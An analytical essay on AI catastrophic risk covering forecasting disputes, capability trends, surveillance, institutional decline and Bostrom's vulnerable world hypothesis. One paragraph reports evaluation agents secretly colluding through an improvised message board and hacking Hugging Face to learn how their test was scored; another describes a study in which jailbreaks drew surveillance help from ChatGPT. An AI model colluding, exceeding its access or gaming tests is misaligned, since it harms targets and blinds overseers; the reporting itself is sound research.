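These judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament where AI experts and superforecasters (people with training and strong records in forecasting) tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

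Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that track records can't show which forecasters to trust about rare events. A forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she would disagree with a perfect forecaster on only one question in a hundred, and even there their scores would barely differ.

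If her minimum is ε, the average gap between their scores is roughly ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. Luck makes individual scores vary much more, with a variance of about 0.1. Over N forecasts, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to about √(0.1/N), so N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule, or 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule, before the gap shows. If ε is 0.01, that means a hundred million forecasts and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

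The logarithmic rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are inflated for this and other reasons, such as the tendency of worried people to take up forecasting. The calculation shows that an inflated estimate would go undetected, though it doesn't prove that the estimates are inflated.

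Narayanan and Kapoor also ask what kind of uncertainty a probability expresses. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it was on course to do so. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war mostly reflects how unpredictable people are, and more research won't remove that unpredictability. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is more like the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could help to find out. They call such risks "speculative", by which they don't mean improbable.

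A reader's comment under the essay objects that the uncertainty that prevents anyone from showing that the risk is high also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI is unnecessary. They had partly anticipated this in a footnote, which places the burden of proof on whoever asks a government to limit people's freedom. People can apply this principle of legitimate government differently. Someone who believes that AI companies are imposing a danger on everyone else will think the companies should have to justify themselves. A government that refuses to put a number on the risk also still has to judge it, because leaving AI alone is sensible only if the risk is fairly low.

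### What 81 papers take for granted

If the numbers are guesses, the case for existential risk depends on the arguments behind them. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic papers on the subject. On 27 September 2024 they searched two scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, 188 after removing duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers in full. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

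Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as humanity's competitor and measure its progress by games and tests. A sizable share assume that a dangerous AI would be conscious or sentient, often treating this as a matter of time. Many calculate dates or probabilities, which they think makes guesswork look precise. Almost none discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. One exception is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and declining research productivity will slow AI's growth.

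The neglect of material conditions is a serious gap, because a system that runs in data centres depends on the people who build and power them. The assumption of consciousness matters less than Bareis and colleagues suggest. A chess program can win without being aware of anything, and the usual argument about loss of control requires only a system that pursues an aim effectively. Papers that bring in sentience add a weak premise that the argument doesn't need.

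The review excluded books and blogs, where much of the writing on existential risk appears, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics also seem to publish outside these two databases. They mostly write "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts, so it is hard to tell how common each assumption is. A review of this kind also cannot show that the danger is unreal, since people can argue badly for something true. Bareis and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" more than plausible scenarios that policymakers must prioritise.

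### How the objections fared in 2026

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) made the bolder, testable claim that none of the phenomena needed for an AI catastrophe had been observed by the end of November 2025. El Louadi, a scholar at the University of Tunis, listed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that could not be fixed. Like the critics who see extinction talk as a distraction, he thought the real danger was surveillance capitalism and concentrated computing power.

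El Louadi's evidence was weak even then. He compared rising spending on research, from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But no model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. He also presented a graph of smooth progress with no acceleration, but he had derived its line from the growth in computing power, using a standard formula, so it would have looked smooth however the models had performed. He added that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. For most of those years no machine could do AI research, so the lack of an explosion is very weak evidence against a future one.

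Capabilities have since grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and that an update in November 2026 found some abilities still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

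These results come from tasks with checkable answers, and a 50 per cent success rate is far below what a hospital would accept. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said this didn't surprise him. He and Narayanan had argued that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. That point still stands, although models can now complete much longer measurable tasks.

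El Louadi's claim about self-improvement has fared worse. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to a summary by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

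AI that speeds up AI research is still some way short of an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement would produce enough extra research to bring the next one sooner, even without more chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. The doubled pace rules out the strictest view, that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have held progress back, though a shortage could still do so later. The record so far is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of a gradual increase in automation with no single moment of take-off, but the increase has been fast. It also took place inside an AI company, where the barriers that slow adoption in a hospital hardly apply.

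In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes an attack that lasted several days. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 had been exchanging messages on a board they improvised in a shared software store, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI didn't know at the time that they were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and it asked the investigators to examine only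 7 to 13 July.

El Louadi had described AI models as narrow statistical artefacts without agency, which is hard to reconcile with hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack nobody ordered. But the incident killed no one and doesn't show that such behaviour is impossible to correct, so his statement that nobody had seen lethal, intractable misalignment remains true.

The break-in also weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI, and unreliable systems to fail tests before anyone trusted them. Here the harm happened during a test, and the agents were trying to find out how the test worked. An agent that succeeds in that could get a good score without being safe. The break-in does make their practical advice, to restrict each system's access and strengthen the defences of likely targets, more convincing. It does the same for Clarke's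 warning about delegation. On his scale, OpenAI's staff had the power to intervene, but because they didn't know about the attack, they had no more control over it than people have at the sixth level.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, expected fast progress and still guessed too low. She calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a longest time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her own guess to 24 hours. Early in 2026 a new model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the tests include few very long tasks, and the time a person would need for those is more often a guess than a measurement.

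Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that time horizons measure capability rather than use. A longer horizon doesn't show how far businesses have reorganised their work around AI, and factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. Their argument about slow adoption therefore still holds, except perhaps inside AI companies.

Their objection to extinction probabilities also survives. They accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably do so again, but they deny that this skill carries over to an event with no precedent, and nothing that happened in 2026 set one. The same reasoning counts against their claim that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They based that claim on research into other kinds of forecast, which by their own argument is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

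## Mass surveillance and institutional decline as routes to catastrophe

Surveillance scholars have their own theory of catastrophe, in which people use AI to watch everyone else. It doesn't require a misaligned AI. AI reduces the work of reading the data that institutions already collect, so a government can easily find the people it wants to pressure. Others notice and begin to censor themselves. Opposition weakens, rulers' mistakes go uncorrected, and eventually nobody may be able to reverse the change. The evidence for the early steps is fairly good, but it is much weaker for the later ones.

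### The cost of reading everyone's data

Writing about dataveillance, Clarke argued that computers removed the labour of following people. This applied to payments, addresses and other records that fit into database columns. Someone still had to read a letter or listen to a phone call to understand it, so a state could store far more conversation than its staff could review.

In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a July 2026 op-ed on Schneier on Security, Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argue that AI removes a limit on surveillance, the need for human analysts to interpret what people write to one another and answer complicated questions about where they have been and what they did. They contrast this with the FBI's pursuit of alleged communists in the 1950s and 1960s, which relied on wiretaps, opened mail, informants and paper index cards.

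AI also makes old data more useful by making it easier to analyze. The Argument, an online magazine, quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that with AI, a huge volume of citizens' data could be "transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated". The magazine adds that the surveillance system the United States built after the attacks of September 2001 becomes more powerful even if it collects nothing new. A law that only restricts new collection would therefore not limit how AI is used to analyze existing data.

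Much of the technology needed for mass surveillance comes from ordinary academic research. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined computer-vision papers and the patents that cite them. Most of these documents dealt with targeting human bodies or body parts. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Part of that increase must reflect the growth of the field, and a patent doesn't show that anybody used the invention.

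A facial recognition system takes skill to build, but anyone can open a chatbot. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, worked with Nicholas Vincent to test how much help ChatGPT would give. They wrote 110 requests in seven categories, which included:

- planning physical surveillance, such as camera networks and biometric checkpoints;
- profiling, locating or unmasking a particular person;
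- writing surveillance software;
- disinformation and censorship.

Half of the requests stated the task in plain language. The rest were "jailbreaks", which are worded to get around a model's safety training. Hussain and Vincent used the versions of ChatGPT on its public website between March and May 2026 and read every answer themselves.

ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. In some answers, it said it was refusing but still supplied detailed instructions or working code. When it did help, it rarely mentioned a policy against such uses or suggested a more private way to do the task.

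These figures don't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain and Vincent tried early prompts on ChatGPT and adjusted their approach to what worked, and they included tasks with innocent uses, such as connecting several cameras to facial recognition. The plain requests and the jailbreaks described different scenarios, so the difference between 33 and 40 doesn't measure the effect of jailbreaking. They also asked for a single paragraph or a piece of code, which is far less than a working system.

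The test does show that a commercial model's refusals are a weak barrier against an amateur. They matter less to a government, which can hire engineers or run an open model, though some officials apparently use ChatGPT too. Hussain recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it traced to China. Their users had been debugging a tool meant to find human rights protests on social media and report them to the Chinese authorities.

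AI surveillance still requires some human labour because the systems make mistakes. If a system reads the messages of 60 million people and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 60,000 false suspects, and a state that wants to treat them fairly needs officials to check every case. A state willing to punish innocent people can skip these checks, so AI lowers the cost of surveillance most for the governments that people have most reason to fear.

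### From reading to pressure

Once analysis takes little effort, an authority can single out individuals, rather than sort whole postcodes as the marketing firm in Lyon's example did. China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, and Penney and Schneier tell the story of Lao Duan, who lost his job, couldn't repay his loans and ended up on a blacklist. When he visited Beijing, the city's system recognised his face at a major intersection, and a large electronic billboard displayed his face, name and citizen ID number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

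Penney and Schneier expect future systems to work like speed cameras for every rule, including those against littering and jaywalking. Almost everyone breaks minor rules, so an authority that sees every breach can choose whom to punish and still claim to be enforcing the law. Penney and Schneier report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring to track immigrants, dissidents, journalists and protesters.

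They also quote Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, who said that "citizens will be on their best behavior" because of constant recording. They conclude that the purpose of such systems is to frighten people. Ellison may have meant only that crime would fall, but cameras that deter muggers can also deter protesters. These cases show that some governments apply pressure in this way, but not how much this changes everyone else's behaviour.

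### Whether people censor themselves

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, reading or association because they think they may be watched. American courts have been sceptical of such claims for decades. In 1972 the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to the army's surveillance of civilians because a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm, and in 2013 it dismissed a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency on similar grounds. The effect is also hard to measure, because researchers have to count things that people didn't say or read. Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of the theory, admitted in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

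*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) uses public page-view data to compare how often people read certain Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks made NSA surveillance of the internet front-page news. Penney chose 48 articles that matched the terrorism keywords on a list the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". His data covered more than 81 million page views from January 2012 to August 2014.

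Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19 per cent. But a comparison of averages can mislead if readership was already changing, so Penney also used a segmented regression. This fits a line to the months before an event and lets the line's height and slope both change afterwards:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × postslope + error

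Y is the total number of views in a month. β₀ is the level at the start and β₁ is the monthly trend. The intervention term switches on in June 2013, so β₂ measures the sudden jump or fall. The postslope term counts the months since then, so β₃ measures any change in the trend.

With all 48 articles, Penney found a sudden fall of 995,085 views and no significant change in trend. But the article on Hamas distorted the data because its readership soared during the wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney excluded it, the sudden fall shrank to 693,617 views, just under a quarter of the May total, and the trend reversed, from a rise of 41,421 views a month before the fall to a decline of 26,092 a month after it. There is therefore evidence of an immediate fall with or without that article, but the evidence of a lasting one depends on excluding it, which Penney had good reason to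 do.

English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15 per cent of its traffic that June, which accounts for much of the fall. To allow for this, Penney compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with articles on security agencies and on infrastructure such as bridges. The sensitive articles lost about 26 per cent of their traffic, while traffic to the infrastructure articles hardly changed.

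The security articles are harder to interpret. In one analysis, their traffic fell by 19 per cent, which was not statistically significant and left a gap of only seven percentage points between them and the sensitive articles. After Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the next, the security articles lost 7 per cent and the sensitive articles 25 per cent, a gap of 18 points.

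Penney had no true control group, because the revelations could reach anyone. Other events, such as the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, could also have affected how much people read about terrorism. If the bombing drew readers to these articles, views would have fallen again by the summer even if nobody feared the NSA. The comparison groups can't rule this out, because the bombing gave people little reason to read about the subjects those groups covered, such as bridges.

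Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint. But an earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent after the same revelations. Some chilling effect therefore seems likely, but its size and duration are uncertain.

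In June 2013, too, public knowledge of surveillance changed, rather than the surveillance itself. The NSA had already been collecting data, but readers who didn't know about it carried on as usual. Surveillance frightens people only if they know about it, but that knowledge also puts a state's opponents on their guard, so secret surveillance is better for finding them. A government can get most of both advantages by announcing that it is watching without saying whom, as in Bentham's panopticon.

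Penney has since developed this into a broader theory. In the op-ed on Schneier on Security, he and Schneier say that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority each strengthen a chilling effect. They say the effects add up, and that AI surveillance will combine all four continuously. If uncertainty frightens people, an inaccurate system might chill them more than an accurate one, because even innocent people couldn't feel safe. The op-ed cites no measurement of how much stronger AI makes the effect, so this part of the theory is still a forecast.

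### Losing the means of correction

Self-censorship matters for catastrophic risk if it prevents a society from noticing and fixing its mistakes. Penney and Schneier illustrate this with same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. Many people once thought both were immoral, and the law forbade them. Public opinion changed first and the law followed, but only because some people had already broken the rules and let others see that this caused no disaster. Under surveillance that caught every breach, they argue, people would stop breaking such rules and social progress would become impossible.

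"Impossible" is too strong for the evidence. Both changes took place in a country whose government had run large programmes of domestic surveillance, and East Germany's government fell in 1989 despite its huge network of informers. Penney and Schneier would reply that AI surveillance has no real precedent and makes the older systems look archaic. Informers can also get tired, take pity on someone or change sides, which software doesn't do of its own accord. The reply is fair, but it leaves them without historical evidence that AI surveillance would last.

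### Harms that add up

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to fit this sort of decline into the theory of existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system escapes control and wipes people out. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually wear down a society's resilience until a shock triggers a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission does much harm. Her examples of these disruptions include bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, unaccountable systems and political or economic instability.

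Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society has a 1 per cent chance of failing to recover from each serious shock, such as a war or a pandemic. Over 50 independent shocks, the chance that it fails to recover from at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If institutional decline, which would not look like an extinction threat on its own, raises the chance per shock to 2 per cent, the total rises to about 64 per cent.

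*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that AI could be an "existential risk factor". The philosopher Toby Ord uses this term for something that might not destroy humanity's prospects directly but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push countries to use or invent terrible weapons.

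Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI surveillance may make an existential catastrophe more likely, since it gives a state more knowledge of its citizens and more power over them. For instance, a doctor who fears the authorities may not report a new disease. AI can also change how states deal with one another and with companies. States may neglect safety as they race one another. As an example involving companies, when Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. None of these mechanisms requires AI more advanced than what existed in 2022, so doubts about superintelligence are not a reason to reject them.

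The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the idea into claims that people can examine separately. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms. He includes surveillance, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and lower wages. The second is that these harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone:

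H(1, 2, …, n) ≫ H(1) + H(2) + … + H(n)

The last claim is that the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The second claim is the distinctive one, and examples are easy to imagine. A government with a file on every citizen can tailor its propaganda to each of them, and someone who has lost a job to automation and lives on state benefits risks more by protesting.

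Bales asks whether a catastrophe could still happen if the usual route to disaster is assumed away. In his scenario, no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. He compares his method to the way NASA studies how a mission might fail. He leaves out most of AI's benefits and says he is showing that a polycrisis is plausible, not that it is likely.

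That is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it doesn't show how this danger compares with misalignment. Harms can also weaken one another. For example, a flood of fake messages and images would make surveillance data less reliable.

### Institutions that stop working

Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog, a privacy scholar, and Jessica Silbey argue that widespread AI use might damage a society's ability to correct itself even if nobody used AI for surveillance. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), they say that guarantees of privacy and equality would not be enough to save institutions from AI. By an institution they mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine, law or journalism, which hospitals, courts and newspapers put into practice. Institutions survive because people trust them and because they can change without abandoning their own rules.

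Hartzog and Silbey think AI damages institutions in three ways, one of which is by eroding expertise. A junior employee who gives a task to a machine doesn't learn to do it and has nothing to pass on to a successor. Staff have to find and fix the machine's mistakes when it is wrong, and they lose their skills when it is right.

AI also cuts short decision-making. If an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn that her costs have gone up but not why, so she has no reasoning to dispute. Automation also removes people who might refuse an order. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed instructions by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be an error in the warning system.

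The remaining harm is isolation. People who work with an agreeable chatbot get less practice at disagreeing with colleagues, and institutions need disagreement to change. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey on "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the workers who had received some, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative as a result and 42 per cent less trustworthy.

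The survey shows that careless use of AI annoys people at work, but it is weak evidence that courts or universities will collapse. Hartzog and Silbey also say that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces an original idea, but AI's recent results in mathematics contradict this. Their argument about expertise may get stronger as AI improves, because employers will have less reason to train beginners. Hartzog and Silbey still call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" in the abstract of their June 2026 revision.

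Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that they never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract of his response, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they measure AI against ideal institutions, when real ones often fall short. He also wants them to consider where AI might repair some of those faults. For example, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between a chatbot's imperfect advice and no advice.

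The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He sees Perlman as arguing for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, whereas Hartzog and Silbey in effect apply a precautionary principle, under which society shouldn't wait for proof before acting against a catastrophic and irreversible loss. Applying that principle makes sense if the loss would be irreversible, but Hartzog and Silbey assert irreversibility more than they demonstrate it.

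Horwitz also doubts that AI started the decline. In 2020 the *New York Times* gave in to its reporters' revolt against its opinion editor, which he takes as a sign that respect for institutional roles had already weakened. He calls AI an accelerant on a house that is already burning. Hartzog and Silbey partly agree, saying that institutions have been fragile for some time and that removing AI wouldn't necessarily fix them. If so, limits on AI might slow the decline, but institutions would also need repairs unrelated to technology.

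### Whether slow erosion is existential

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His examples include a permanent dictatorship and an irreversible collapse of civilisation. He sets no minimum speed in this definition, so a slow catastrophe could qualify. But he also writes that he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which would exclude a long series of harms. Kasirzadeh rejects that restriction. The disagreement is partly verbal, because her own account ends with a shock and a collapse. But it also has practical consequences, because if erosion turns a survivable shock into a fatal one, privacy law and independent courts are part of the defence against existential risk.

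Permanence is the harder condition to meet. A surveillance state that ruled one country for fifty years would be a catastrophe for its people, but humanity could recover. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the army refused to shoot or other countries intervened. AI might take over the army's work and so remove its ability to refuse, but it would not obviously prevent other countries from intervening, and Bales assumes that power will remain divided among many governments and companies. On that assumption, a permanent world dictatorship is unlikely, and a polycrisis would have to destroy humanity's prospects some other way, such as through war or the collapse of civilisation. The evidence therefore supports the fear of a catastrophe for whole societies much better than the fear of an existential one.

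The accumulative theory is also in danger of becoming impossible to refute. Every new harm seems to confirm it, and if no collapse follows, a defender can say that society hasn't reached the threshold yet. Kasirzadeh suggests how researchers might set such thresholds but leaves the task to other work. Several findings would nevertheless count against the theory:

- governments that have adopted mass surveillance often give it up after elections, lawsuits or protests;
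- people return to sensitive reading and speech within a few years, even though they know the surveillance continues;
- courts, hospitals and newspapers that use AI keep their skills and the public's trust as well as similar ones that don't;
- cheap analysis helps journalists and auditors expose officials as much as it helps officials watch the public.

Penney and Schneier believe the first of these is possible. They call for banning facial recognition, limiting how long organisations keep data and breaking up powerful alliances between states and technology companies. In proposing these measures, they assume that democracies can still change course, though perhaps not indefinitely.

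### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense made the surveillance of citizens a question of who controls a frontier model. Amodei's essay on AI and citizens' data appeared a few weeks before his "showdown" with the Trump administration, according to The Argument. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to national security.

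The refusal doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans. A government may reasonably object to a contractor that sets conditions on how the country is defended, since voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Anthropic held that some uses were dangerous enough to rule out in advance. Surveillance scholars have reason to be uncomfortable with both sides, since many distrust the state's efforts to collect data and many also would not trust a technology company to guard the public's privacy.

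The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the court rulings on both designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

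That argument matters beyond this contract because software that replaces the analysts who once read the files also replaces people who could have refused to read them. The company that trains the software can build in some refusals, but a military customer sees that ability as a way for an outsider to interfere with its operations. Neither ruling settled whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and if one company declines such work, the government can look for another that accepts it.

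Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In mid-November the September ruling still stood.

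## Universal surveillance proposed as a defence

Surveillance scholars mostly see mass surveillance as a possible cause of catastrophe, but it could also prevent one. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that a future invention could make mass destruction so easy that a society could survive only by monitoring everyone all the time. He doesn't say that governments should start now, though some critics read him that way.

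### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

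Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Sooner or later people would have begun destroying cities, some of them out of curiosity.

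Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

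Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1, "easy nukes".** A technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
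- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** A few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so.
- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the total is devastating.
- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden danger, and people who mean no harm set it off. The name comes from a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the planet into a different form of matter.

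The types matter because watching individuals mainly helps with Type-1, which would include an AI that gave any angry person the skill to make a biological weapon. But Bostrom puts a race between developers of superintelligent AI under Type-2a, since each may launch an unsafe system for fear that a rival will do so first. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help with that type and thinks it could make things worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states very good at taxing and conscripting their own people. Even perfect surveillance of citizens would therefore do little about one of the main routes to catastrophic AI risk.

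### Why other defences might fail

Bostrom considers several less drastic defences against a Type-1 technology. Ending all technological development would require stopping invention almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours avoiding particular dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and developing protective technologies before destructive ones. These measures delay the danger, but may not be enough if no protection is possible. Censorship fails once someone else makes the same discovery, and controls on materials fail if the ingredients are as common as glass.

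Bostrom estimates that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million or everyone, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore just as uncertain. Halving the residual shrinks it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That removes about a tenth of the risk if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, and a twentieth if it covers six.

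Deterrence fails for a similar reason. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon even if they were certain to be caught. He offers no measurement, but points out that the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. If punishment can't deter these people, the state has to stop them before they act. Bostrom calls this preventive policing, and it requires watching people closely enough to notice their preparations.

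Bostrom argues that it might be too late to build a universal surveillance system once the danger was obvious. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. A state might therefore need to build the system in advance and keep it on standby. Bostrom accepts that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use the system.

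The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on controlling technology too soon. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that people could identify catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. A partial map might well help a funder decide what not to support, but a detailed one would also help anyone looking for a dangerous technology, much as Szilard's warning would have.

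### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes what intensive preventive policing might look like in a vignette called "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or dispatch police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of how a government might use such a system.

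The vignette includes some safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can hide faces and names until investigators need them. AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In another version, the system sends an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

In this system a machine actually watches everyone, whereas Bentham's prison relies on inmates not knowing whether they are being watched. The system has to work this way because its targets are people who aren't deterred by the fear of being caught.

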